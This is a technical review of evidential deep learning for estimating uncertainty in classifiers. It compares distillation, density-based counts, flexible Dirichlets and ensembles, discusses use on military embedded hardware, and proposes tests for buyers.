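On CIFAR-10 the new method leads belief matching by about 0.005, which hardly justifies a hundred extra training runs. The case is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble averaged 0.76 at detecting unfamiliar pictures, against at most 0.71 for the six methods that learn from labels. Shen and colleagues report that their own method was also clearly ahead of those six. Distilled dropout scored only 0.59, so distillation helps only if the teachers are good.

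Some of the gain on CIFAR-100 may be unrelated to faithful uncertainty. The student learns from the predictions of a hundred networks, while the other methods learn from one label per image. As its accuracy shows, the student ends up with better class probabilities, which alone could improve detection.

None of the nine methods is a plain ensemble, so the results cannot show how much of its teachers' performance the student keeps, or whether five networks run side by side would have done better. Detection improved as Shen and colleagues raised the number of teachers from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100, so training compute is hard to cut without worsening detection. Once trained, the student needs about as much compute as any other evidential network.

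### Inputs the student was never distilled on

A user would most want the student to reproduce how much its teachers' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues assume that as data accumulate, the teachers' predictions will converge on familiar inputs but still differ on unfamiliar ones. Whether this holds depends on the model, because retrained versions of a rigid model such as logistic regression converge to the same predictions on all inputs.

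Even where the assumption holds, the student's loss covers only training images. If the teachers split evenly between "truck" and "car" on a vehicle none of them has seen, that split never enters the loss. Distillation therefore gives the Dirichlet a meaningful target on familiar inputs but leaves it as unconstrained elsewhere as ordinary evidential training does.

The subsets probably help a little here. In an ordinary ensemble, every member trains on every picture, so members that fit the labels closely will nearly agree on all of them. With 80% subsets, about 20 of the 100 teachers haven't trained on a given picture. The student therefore trains on some of the disagreement that new pictures of familiar objects would cause, but not on the disagreement that unfamiliar objects would cause.

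The detection scores do not show whether the student learns anything more from its teachers. It did well on images it was never distilled on, but so did belief matching, which has no teachers. Both networks may produce less evidence when they detect fewer of the features they learned in training. A direct test would compare the student's spread with its teachers' spread on the same unfamiliar images.

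Distillation needs no labels, so an engineer can partly remedy this by running the teachers on any unlabelled pictures and adding the results to the student's training set. The student would then learn the teachers' disagreement about those pictures. As with prior networks, the benefit is only assured for the kinds of input included in the training set.

### Counting nearby examples

Carlotti and colleagues propose an estimate of the count that an evidential classifier lacks. In a small region around an input x, the expected number of training examples is the size of the training set times the density of the data at x. They replace the fixed 1/λ with this product:

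αₖ(x) = 1 + n × d(x) × tₖ(x)

Here n is the number of training examples, d(x) comes from a density model, and tₖ(x) is the probability of class k from an ordinary classifier. With ten classes, the vacuity is 1 for an input with no training examples nearby, 0.1 for one with 90 nearby, and 0.01 for one with 990. A type of vehicle that appears once in the data therefore gets a higher vacuity than one that appears ten thousand times, a difference the fixed target could not produce.

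Engineers can train the density model and the classifier separately, and the classifier could be a random forest instead of a neural network. Each prediction takes one pass through the classifier and one evaluation of the density.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that, as n grows, the Dirichlet converges to a Dirac distribution at the true class probabilities if the density model converges to the true density and the classifier converges to those probabilities. This meets Bengs and colleagues' requirement that uncertainty vanish in the limit. However, if the classifier converges to the true probabilities, any count that grows without limit gives the same result, even one that grows far too fast or too slowly. The theorem therefore does not show that the Dirichlet's width is right for a training set of realistic size, and Carlotti and colleagues leave such guarantees to future work.

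The formula also omits a volume. A density is a number of examples per unit of volume, so n × d(x) has to be multiplied by the volume of the region that counts as "nearby" to give a count. Leaving that volume out sets it to 1, in whatever units the inputs have. On a plane, doubling the radius of the region turns 90 neighbours into about 360 and cuts the vacuity from 0.1 to 0.03. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues estimate density over 640 features, where doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2⁶⁴⁰, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁹².

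The scale multiplies every count by the same factor, so it does not change how vacuity ranks inputs, but it does change what a vacuity of 0.1 means. Carlotti and colleagues include a scale parameter for the density and report that their results are robust to it. A hand-set number still determines the absolute size of the uncertainty, although the data now determine how it varies between inputs.

### What the density model contributes

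Carlotti and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and spectra from the LAMOST telescope. For the spectra, the classifier separated galaxies from quasars, and stars served as the unfamiliar class. On digits, the method's AUROC for detecting other characters was above 0.999. Some results on the two harder problems follow.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 pictures | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, spectra | AUROC, stars |
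|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential network | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 | 49.6% | 0.493 |
| Posterior network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 | 73.3% | 0.532 |
| Density-based counts | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 | 89.3% | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 | 89.3% | 0.743 |

With a single pass, the method comes close to the ensemble on images but falls behind it on spectra. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the lower score for stars to the low-level features that stellar spectra share with those of galaxies and quasars, and to the small training set, which limits the density model.

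They also removed one component at a time. Without the density model, every input has the same total evidence, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.50, the level of random guessing. This confirms the critics' point that a constant total carries no information. Without the classifier, accuracy dropped to guessing, but detection stayed at 0.900 and 0.969, the same as for the full method in that experiment. Detection therefore depends entirely on the density model, and the Dirichlet combines its score with the classifier's probabilities.

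Removing n did not change accuracy or detection, but it made the probabilities much worse. The Brier score on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.10 to 0.77, close to the 0.90 of an even guess over ten classes. The network still chose the right class 95% of the time, but the count of imaginary observations was now so small that the prior outweighed the classifier.

Posterior networks already multiply the number of examples in each class by that class's density at x. By Bayes' rule, this equals the product Carlotti and colleagues use, so the two methods differ in how they estimate it. A posterior network learns its features and densities together under one loss, and Carlotti and colleagues attribute its poorer results to measuring density among learned features.

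But their own method does the same on two of its three datasets. They estimated density directly from the pixels for digits, but from a trained classifier's features for CIFAR-10 and the spectra. Shen and colleagues demonstrated the risk of using learned features. They trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot them. As intended, the density model gave high uncertainty wherever there were no training examples. But the network had mapped unfamiliar pictures onto the same region as familiar ones, so the unfamiliar pictures also received high density.

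Shen and colleagues present this as a limit of density models in moderately many dimensions. They tested 6 to 16 features, and in the table of distillation results the natural posterior network, which uses one density model for all classes, detected unfamiliar pictures far worse than guessing. But the experiment with two features points to another cause, since a perfect density model would have failed there too. Carlotti and colleagues also got good results with 640 features, which suggests that the number of dimensions is not decisive. The classifier's features need to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, and training on class labels does not reward this. If a classifier has learned to recognise trucks by their wheels and cargo beds, a new kind of launcher on a truck chassis may land in the densest part of the truck region.

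### Examples that stop teaching

Most other repairs change the loss or the output layer, and a result from Shen and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about them. They replaced the losses of several evidential methods with a squared error between the logarithm of each output parameter and the logarithm of a fixed target, such as (101, 1, 1) for "truck". The networks detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as before. If the form of the loss matters so little, a more elegant loss is unlikely to help unless it also changes the target.

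A loss can also fail more simply, by teaching the network nothing. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* described in 2023 how training stalls on examples with zero evidence, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* extends that analysis. Training adjusts a network in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each raw score. In an evidential network this is a product:

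gradient = (change in loss per unit of evidence) × (change in evidence per unit of raw score)

Suppose a network outputs no evidence for any of three classes when shown a picture of a truck. The derivative of the log loss of the mean probability with respect to the truck evidence is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, a strong signal to raise that evidence. The gradient for the raw score is this derivative multiplied by the slope of the activation function. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for every negative score, so the gradient is 0 and the network learns nothing from the picture. An ordinary classifier that gives "truck" a probability of one third has the same error but a gradient of −2/3. Replacing the ReLU with an exponential keeps the gradient nonzero, but at a raw score of −5 it is still only about −0.004.

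In a test with four handwritten digits, an ordinary network learned all four within a few steps. An evidential network with a ReLU learned two, reduced the evidence for the other two to zero, and was still at 50% accuracy after 100 steps. The usual penalty cannot correct this, because it lowers evidence for the wrong classes and never raises it for the right one.

The remedy is an additional term in the loss:

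Extra term = −vacuity × (raw score of the true class), if that score is negative

At zero evidence the vacuity is 1, so the gradient for the true class is −1. The term weakens as evidence grows and disappears once the score is positive.

On CIFAR-100, a network with a ReLU reached 55.5% accuracy, one with an exponential reached 75.8%, and one with an exponential and the extra term reached 76.0%. Nearly all of the improvement in this easy setting therefore comes from replacing the ReLU with an exponential. The extra term matters more when the penalty is strong. At a penalty weight of 1, accuracy was 34% without the term and about 70% with it. However, the network with the term was badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.264. The network without it had a calibration error of only 0.016, largely because it had collapsed into near-uniform predictions whose low confidence matched its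 low accuracy.

This repair makes evidential networks easier to train but does not address what their uncertainty means. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* fairly calls its work "orthogonal" to the critiques of reliability. An engineer still sets the penalty weight by hand. On test images altered to cause mistakes, a network trained without the penalty kept its vacuity low as the attack grew stronger. Larger weights made vacuity rise under attack but lowered accuracy.

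### Outputs with several peaks

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, change the shape of the output. A single Dirichlet with parameters above 1 has one peak, so it cannot express the belief that a vehicle is either certainly a truck or certainly a car. Their flexible Dirichlet is a weighted mixture with one component per class:

Σ qₖ × Dir(α with τ added to the parameter of class k)

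The network outputs the parameters α, the weights q and the number τ. If α is (1, 1, 1), q is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and τ is 20, the mixture is half Dir(21, 1, 1) and half Dir(1, 21, 1). Its mean probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, the same as for the single Dirichlet (11, 11, 1), but the standard deviation of the probability of "truck" is 0.44 instead of 0.10. The ordinary Dirichlet is a special case, with τ = 1 and weights proportional to α.

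This distinction is useful because it separates a truly ambiguous picture from a clear one that the network cannot read. But a network cannot learn it from single labels, and the loss Yoon and Kim use discourages the two-peaked answer. That loss is the squared error averaged over the output distribution, plus a squared error for the weights q. As in the 2018 loss, the average includes the variance. In the example, the variance adds 0.38 to the loss for the mixture and 0.02 for the single Dirichlet, although both make the same prediction.

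The loss has no KL penalty and no λ, so its ideal output is a Dirac distribution, as with other averaged losses that lack a regulariser. A flexible network would approach this output by increasing α without limit. In practice, spectral normalisation prevents this by capping how much a layer can amplify its input, which limits the evidence. The cap serves the same role as λ, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

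Some of their results look like counterevidence but may have other explanations. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the trained network output a distribution with two peaks, one for each. Since the loss favours a single peak for such a digit, the two peaks presumably come from the limits on the network or from where training stopped. Yoon and Kim also trained on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while it moved erratically for the 2018 network. The extra training steps that come with more data could explain the decline, as in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

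The method detected unfamiliar inputs well. Yoon and Kim measure detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC but also depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method scored 0.912 on house numbers, compared with 0.791 for the 2018 network and 0.855 for the best earlier variant. On pictures from CIFAR-100, it led that variant by only 0.002. On corrupted pictures, it beat an ordinary classifier's confidence by about 0.03 to 0.04, while the 2018 network did worse than the ordinary classifier at every severity. The comparison included dropout but no ensemble. With the extra outputs, predictions took only 1.3% longer than with a standard evidential network.

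### A cap on the evidence

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, start with the opposite concern, that evidence grows too large. The 2018 penalty exempts the true class, so a network can lower its loss by enlarging its features and weights until the evidence for that class is very large. They argue that such a network assigns large amounts of evidence even to random noise.

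Their remedy has two parts. The loss keeps the squared error but extends the KL penalty to all the evidence, with a weight β. A new output layer also compares the direction of the picture's feature vector with a learned direction for each class:

Evidence for class k = softplus(γ × (cosine − m))

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU, and γ and m are learned numbers. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the evidence for each class has a ceiling, which is 10 when γ = 20 and m = 0.5. Increasing the length of a feature vector no longer adds evidence, because the cosine depends only on direction.

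Tang and colleagues report better results than other evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and noise, and in driving scenes. The ceiling is a sensible safeguard against evidence growing without limit. But the new loss is the one that Shen and colleagues attributed to the 2018 paper, so their theorem applies to it. Without the ceiling, β, which is set by hand, determines the width of the ideal output, whatever the size of the training set.

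Tang and colleagues derive the loss from variational inference, but β still has to be chosen. The derivation assumes that labels are scattered around the class probabilities with variance σ², and multiplying through by 2σ² gives exactly their loss with β = 2σ². Choosing β therefore means choosing σ², and no value is obviously right for a label that is either "truck" or "car".

They also prove that adding 1 to the evidence, as Sensoy and colleagues did, minimises a bound on the network's error on new data. They consider only prior values of 1 or more, so the proof shows that the smallest value they allow gives the lowest bound. The bound concerns prediction error, so it doesn't show whether vacuity measures ignorance.

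### Baselines that move

Most of these papers report large gains over the 2018 network, but their results for that network vary widely. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 36% in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, 46% in Yoon and Kim's experiments and 63% in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.752 in Carlotti and colleagues' experiments and 0.962 in Shen and colleagues'.

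Differences in architecture and training must account for much of this, and the very small λ that Shen and colleagues used may too. Yoon and Kim took their CIFAR-10 baselines from earlier papers, so differences in tuning could also affect their comparison. The unrepaired 2018 network detected house numbers about as well in Shen and colleagues' runs (0.962) as density-based counts did in Carlotti and colleagues' runs (0.966).

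## What this means for embedded military hardware

Evidential deep learning comes partly from military research. Lance Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2018 paper by Sensoy and colleagues, was then a team leader at the US Army Research Laboratory, and DAIS, a joint US and UK defence research programme, lists the paper among its outputs. An army would want the method because a drone or vehicle carries a small computer, has to classify camera images as it moves, and often works in places that its training images do not cover. If a single pass through the network also gave a reliable measure of ignorance, the system could send doubtful images to a person with almost no extra computation.

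### What the Army researchers wanted

The researchers originally wanted something close to what the critics now ask for. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) argue in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* that a network's confidence should depend on how many training examples of each class resemble the input. They illustrate this with four inputs. Two lie among many examples of a single class and should get confident answers. One lies on the boundary between two classes, with plenty of examples of both, and should get a belief of about 0.5 in each class and low uncertainty. The last lies far from all the training data and should get high uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making* (Kaplan, Cho and colleagues, 2018), presented at an Army symposium, also requires high uncertainty when an input does not resemble the training data.

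The 2018 loss does not guarantee the right answer for either the boundary input or the distant one. At λ = 1, it favours high vacuity when labels are evenly split, however much data there is, and it does not constrain the output for inputs far from the data. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues say that the regulariser raises uncertainty where labels conflict, and that labels conflict where training data are sparse. But labels also conflict where data are plentiful and the pictures are ambiguous, as at the boundary input.

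*Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making* (Kaplan, 2018), a set of slides, shows how the Army researchers meant to use the output. The slides list computing with extremely low size, weight and power among the Army's research gaps, then present an evidential network trained on digits and tested on letters. They end with an invented example about choosing one of three routes through a city. A network classifies the activity in a market as normal or violent from camera images, and outputs its belief in each class along with its vacuity. A second model combines this output with other observations to score each route. When the network's vacuity was 1, the second model's belief that one of the routes was safe was 0.79. When the network's belief in violence was 0.95 and its vacuity was 0.05, the belief that the route was safe fell to 0.02.

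This calculation uses the size of the vacuity, not just how it ranks against the vacuity of other inputs. An engineer could therefore change the route's score by changing λ, even if the network had the same information about the market.

DAIS makes stronger claims for the method than its own tests support. Its summary, *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, says that evidential networks suit "numerous target classification systems" and let decision makers rely on a system only when it is reliable. But it also says that researchers have tested the initial methods on simulated and academic data, and that military data sets for evaluation still have to be developed. It mentions a presentation at a UK defence AI event but no system in service.

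The Army Research Laboratory's announcement *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) concerns a different research programme, on networks of battlefield devices, and a paper about data fusion. It describes teaching neural networks when to say "I am sure" and mentions target recognition as an application, but it never mentions evidential networks, so it is not evidence of their wider adoption.

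### Radar, off-road maps and costly mistakes

Researchers have since applied evidential networks to tasks with clear military relevance. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (Qin, Zou and colleagues, 2025) deals with upgrades to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from reflected radio waves. The same target looks quite different at a finer resolution, so a detector trained on the old images does badly on the new ones, which nobody has labelled yet. Qin and colleagues add an evidential branch to the detector and use its uncertainty to judge which predictions are reliable enough to guide training on the new images. The uncertainty is used to train the detector, not to warn an operator. The work comes from a Chinese university, and the applications it names include target recognition, urban monitoring and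 disaster assessment.

South Korea's Agency for Defense Development has used an evidential network for off-road mapping. In *Evidential Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Uncertainty-aware Bayesian Kernel Inference* (Kim, Seo and Min, 2024), a network labels each pixel of a camera image with a class such as grass, road or vegetation. The system projects these labels onto laser measurements and combines them into a three-dimensional map. It discards the 10% of points with the highest vacuity on a public dataset, and the highest 30% on the agency's own recordings. It then uses each remaining point's vacuity to set how large an area of the map that point influences.

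Discarding uncertain points requires only a ranking of the points by vacuity, and it produced most of the benefit. On the agency's recordings, the average overlap between mapped and true regions was 63.4% when vacuity was not used. Discarding uncertain points raised it to 68.9%, while adjusting each point's area of influence raised it only to 64.9%. The adjustment also depends on the absolute size of the vacuity. With the settings for the public dataset, an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts a point's radius of influence by almost two thirds, so a new λ would probably require new settings. However, the adjustment also made the map's confidence more accurate and filled some of the gaps that discarding points had left.

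The benefit nearly disappeared when the training data came from very different terrain. When the network was trained on the public dataset and tested on the agency's recordings, the overlap was 21.8%, against 22.0% for the standard method, which ignores uncertainty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the two datasets. The result is discouraging for military use, where unfamiliar terrain is a main reason for wanting an uncertainty estimate. Kim and colleagues also did not test discarding points by ordinary softmax confidence, so the experiment does not show that the network had to be evidential.

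*Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where some mistakes are more harmful than others. Its network learns to redistribute the prior values, which are normally 1 for every class, so that a doubtful picture is assigned to a class that would do little harm if wrong. Suppose the evidence for three classes is (2, 1, 0) and the network assigns prior values of (0.2, 0.2, 2.6). The parameters become (2.2, 1.2, 2.6), and the network chooses the third class. If the evidence is (100, 1, 0), the network chooses the first class, as it would with prior values of 1.

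The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the penalty was 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for calling an animal a vehicle, and 50 for calling a vehicle an animal. The average penalty per mistake was 10.37 for the standard evidential network and 2.58 for the best risk-aware version. Both were about 72% to 73% accurate. An existing method that accounts for penalties but ignores uncertainty averaged 4.92.

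The correction cannot help when the network is confidently wrong, as the paper acknowledges, because the evidence then outweighs the prior. Vacuity is the prior's share of the Dirichlet total, so a value of λ that lowers vacuity on all inputs also weakens the correction on all of them.

Neither these papers nor DAIS reports an evidential network in a fielded military system. Such systems may exist without a public record, but there is no documented service experience to compare with the critiques.

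### What one pass saves

The case for a single pass is much stronger on energy and memory use. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) compares several methods on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The networks estimate depth, the distance to whatever each pixel in an image shows. They were trained on one set of indoor scenes and tested on 100 video sequences from another. The table gives the energy and memory that each method adds to a plain depth network, and the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Lower is better in every column.

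| Method | Added energy per image | Added memory | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that also predicts noise | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 | 0.24 |
| Evidential network | 30 mJ | 0.03 MB | 3.51 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 3.87 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Noise prediction plus comparison of views | 61 mJ | 0.24 MB | 1.11 | 0.13 |
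| Evidential network plus comparison of views | 74 mJ | 0.25 MB | 1.12 | 0.16 |

The evidential network's uncertainty estimate added about one sixtieth as much energy use as the ensemble's, and almost no memory use. At 30 images a second, it would draw about 0.9 watts, while the ensemble's would draw about 56 watts on a board that the researchers ran in its 30-watt mode. One depth network takes 27 milliseconds per image and the other nine in the ensemble add 252, so the full ensemble could process fewer than four images a second.

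However, the evidential network's uncertainty estimates were much worse than the ensemble's and barely better than the ordinary network's, with a difference in log loss from the latter that was within the margin of error. On this test, an engineer whose hardware could not run an ensemble would have gained little by choosing an evidential network over an ordinary one with a second output for noise.

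The last two rows show another way to save computation. A moving camera sees the same object from several positions, and a reliable network should place it at the same point in space each time. Sudhakar and colleagues measure how far successive predictions disagree and add this to the network's own uncertainty. The combined estimate was better calibrated than the ensemble's and used about 3% of the energy. After they added the comparison between views, the evidential network had no advantage over the ordinary one. But the method assumes a static scene and a known camera position, so it suits mapping a building better than following a moving vehicle.

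*The Benefit of the Doubt* (Qendro, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) tested another single-pass method, which is not evidential, on two older Jetson boards, the TX2 and the Nano. The method added at most 20% to running time. It calculates how dropout would affect the mean and variance of each layer's output and passes both to the next layer, so it needs random sampling only for the final scores. Engineers can add it to an ordinary network already trained with dropout, without retraining.

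In the same tests, dropout sampling took 20 to 28 times as long as the single-pass method, and ensembles took two to eight times as long. These ranges depend on the number of passes, and the dropout figures probably describe its 30-pass version. Thirty passes of a plain network should take 25 times as long as one pass with a 20% overhead, and ten should take about eight times as long. Memory also limited ensembles on the Nano, which has 4 GB. Those with more than five networks began to rely heavily on swapping, moving data between memory and much slower storage. These were small five-layer networks for motion and speech data, and larger image networks would probably reach the limit sooner.

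### Ensembles that share most of their weights

The members of an ensemble can share most of their weights. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) copies only the normalisation layers for each member. These layers rescale the signals between other layers and hold about 1% of a network's parameters. Memory use therefore stays close to that of one network, and hardware that can process several inputs at once can run all the members in a single pass.

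Ahmed and colleagues report that their method has the same running time as a single network, but this requires spare processing capacity. Five members still need about five times the arithmetic, and a small board already busy with one image may not have that capacity. On ten regression datasets, their method often had the smallest prediction error, but its log loss was worse than a full ensemble's on all ten, which they attribute to tuning for prediction error. Sharing weights also risks making the members so alike that they hardly disagree, as Zamyatin and colleagues found with BatchEnsemble.

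*GroupEnsemble* (2026) gives timings for object detection, which is closer to the military task. A single detector took 10.7 ms per image, a full ensemble 53.4 ms and an ensemble with shared weights 18.4 ms. On foggy street scenes, a combined score for accuracy and uncertainty rose from 9.5 for the single detector to 17.2 for the shared-weight ensemble and 17.5 for the full ensemble. The shared-weight ensemble improved calibration only about half as much as the full ensemble. The comparison did not include an evidential detector.

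An ensemble can use even less computation by copying only the final layer. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) compared this design with dropout and full ensembles on embedded ARM processors, using an extra training term to keep the copies from becoming alike. It was the fastest method tested. The shallow ensemble in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues has a similar structure and was one of the two best methods for detecting heavily corrupted pictures. A fair comparison on a small board should therefore test an evidential network against these less computationally demanding ensembles as well as against ensembles of five or ten complete networks.

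### A budget of 33 milliseconds

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. A network that takes 20 ms fits within that limit and leaves 13 ms for reading the image, tracking objects and other work. Running five such networks in sequence takes 100 ms, which is too long. The shared-weight detector in *GroupEnsemble* fits at 18.4 ms, but the full ensemble does not. But a fixed camera that checks a road once a second has time for even the ten-member depth ensemble, so there is less reason to use an evidential network there.

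One compromise is to run the evidential network on every frame and a separate ensemble of five only on frames with high vacuity. If 11% of frames are flagged, the average time is 20 + 0.11 × 100 = 31 ms, which just fits the time available per frame. But a flagged frame takes 120 ms, during which three or four more arrive. If fog raises the vacuity of every frame, the system slows to about eight frames a second when conditions are hardest. Engineers have to plan for that case, not the average. The ensemble also never runs on frames where the first network is confidently wrong, so it cannot correct the most dangerous errors.

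Running a different ensemble member on each frame keeps the processing time per frame constant. Sudhakar and colleagues tested this for depth. Combined with their comparison of views, it reached a log loss of 0.96, the best in their study, and added 66 mJ of energy use. All ten networks still had to stay in memory. A similar scheme might work for classifying a tracked target vehicle, since five members could each process an image of it within a sixth of a second. Engineers would have to allow for the fact that the members' disagreement would partly reflect changes in the view.

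### Handing a doubtful frame to a person

The simplest rule for involving a person is to refer every frame whose vacuity exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the threshold is 0.3. Under the log loss with a penalty of weight λ on all the evidence, the ideal vacuity of a familiar input is 0.09 at λ = 0.01, so the system handles every familiar frame itself. At λ = 0.1 the ideal vacuity is 0.50, so the system refers every familiar frame, even though the two networks could have learned exactly the same class probabilities.

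Adding classes has a similar effect. With 50 classes and λ = 0.01, the ideal vacuity is 0.33, so extending the list of vehicle types could push every familiar frame over the threshold. A threshold is no more stable under the 2018 loss, because the ideal vacuity for ambiguous inputs still depends on λ.

Each retrained network therefore needs a new threshold. One sensible method is to run the network on familiar frames it did not train on and choose the score that, say, 5% of them exceed. This method depends only on the order of the scores, so it corrects for a change of λ that affects all inputs alike. It sets the false-alarm rate for frames like those in the sample, but it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar objects the system will catch.

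Experiments with a walking robot show how much the choice of sample matters. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) used evidential regression to plan a robot's path up staircases from laser scans. The network ran more than ten times a second on a computer with 16 GB of memory. For each point on the path, it output a region meant to contain the correct position 90% of the time. The researchers rescaled these regions using recordings from two staircases that were not in the training data. On two more such staircases, the rescaled regions contained the correct position only 49% to 73% of the time, depending on how far ahead the point was.

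The problem was that the recordings came from careful human demonstrations, while a robot steering itself drifts off course and sees the stairs from unusual angles. Dong and colleagues simulated such views and used them for both training and rescaling. Coverage rose to between 84% and 92%, and human interventions on the four test staircases fell from eight to one. Without the simulated views, the robot ran into a handrail even with a planner designed to give less weight to uncertain predictions, because the network assigned low uncertainty to its wrong predictions. The improvement came from anticipating a particular kind of shift, which is harder when an opponent chooses what the camera sees.

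Even an accurate detector can produce too many referrals. Suppose 1% of frames show something unfamiliar, and the system refers 90% of those frames and 10% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 frames, it correctly refers 90, misses 10 and needlessly refers 990, so only one referral in twelve is justified. At 30 frames a second, the reviewer would get about three referrals every second. Grouping consecutive frames of the same object would reduce the number of referrals, but the proportion of false alarms could stay much the same.

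These detection rates are also optimistic. They correspond to an AUROC of about 0.965 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to the best results for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, which look nothing alike. With an AUROC of 0.75, roughly what the ensemble and the better evidential networks achieved on unseen types of particle jet, the detector would correctly refer only 37 unfamiliar frames and miss 63, with the same 990 false alarms.

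### Uses the evidence supports

Ranking frames for later review is the best-supported use. Suppose an analyst has time to look at 200 of those 10,000 frames. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 200 highest-scoring frames would include about 64 of the 100 unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.965 and about 13 at 0.75, compared with two in a random selection. Even a weak score therefore helps, and the ranking doesn't depend on the absolute size of the vacuity or on a threshold. Discarding the most uncertain points improved the off-road maps in the same way.

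The evidence also supports using vacuity as one alarm among several. Others could monitor image quality, disagreement between a camera and a radar, or the density of training examples near the input. Suppose two alarms each detect 90% of unfamiliar frames with 10% false alarms, and their errors are independent. Compared with using one alarm, referring only the frames that trigger both would cut needless referrals from 990 to 99, but would also cut correct referrals from 90 to 81. Referring frames that trigger either would catch 99 of the 100 unfamiliar frames but raise needless referrals to 1,881. Real alarms are rarely independent, however. Two scores computed from the same network's features will tend to miss the same objects, so an alarm based on a different sensor is more useful.

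The evidence does not support displaying vacuity to an operator as a level of ignorance. If an engineer changed λ, a display that read "9% unknown" would read "50% unknown", even though the network had been trained on the same pictures. The evidence also does not support using vacuity in further calculations, as in the route-planning example, unless someone has checked its size against measured errors under the conditions of use.

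The system should also not be allowed to act on low vacuity alone. In the referral example, 10 of the 100 unfamiliar frames would pass as familiar, or 63 with the weaker detector. An opponent can increase these numbers by altering inputs to lower their vacuity. The DAIS summary promises that people can rely on the system only when it is reliable, which requires a detector that almost never misses. No published result for evidential networks comes close to that on realistic unfamiliar objects.

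### What a buyer should test

A supplier can report a high AUROC without answering any of these objections. The following tests would tell a buyer more.

1. **Change λ.** Retrain the network with a λ ten times smaller and ten times larger, then compare how each version orders the same frames. If the order changes little, the score may be useful for ranking. The supplier should also show how many frames each version would refer at the proposed threshold.

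2. **Change the size of the training set.** Retrain on a tenth of the data with the same number of training steps, because more steps can lower vacuity by themselves. Then restore the full set but remove most of the pictures of one vehicle type. Vacuity should rise for that type and stay about the same for the others. This directly tests whether the network does what Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues wanted.

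3. **Use real changes in the sensor and the scene.** Record with the intended camera in another season, at longer range and with a dirty lens, and include vehicle types that the network has never seen. The supplier should not have used these recordings to choose λ or the threshold. Ask for the number of misses and false alarms at the expected share of unfamiliar objects, as well as the AUROC.

4. **Compare with the alternatives on the same board.** These should include a full ensemble, an ensemble with shared weights and the softmax confidence of an ordinary network, which costs nothing extra. Give each method the same limits on time and energy where it can meet them, and compare the errors that remain after each has referred the same number of frames. An evidential network that cannot beat softmax confidence here has no advantage to offer.

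5. **Measure the slowest frame.** Run the complete system on the board at its operating temperature, with tracking and communications active, and feed it a long stretch of frames that all trigger a referral.

The third test needs more data than most suppliers are likely to have. To be 95% confident that the system misses no more than 1% of unfamiliar objects, a buyer would need about 300 separate encounters with no misses. Three hundred frames from one video would not count as 300 encounters, because they show the same object under nearly the same conditions. The missing military data sets would have to supply these separate encounters.
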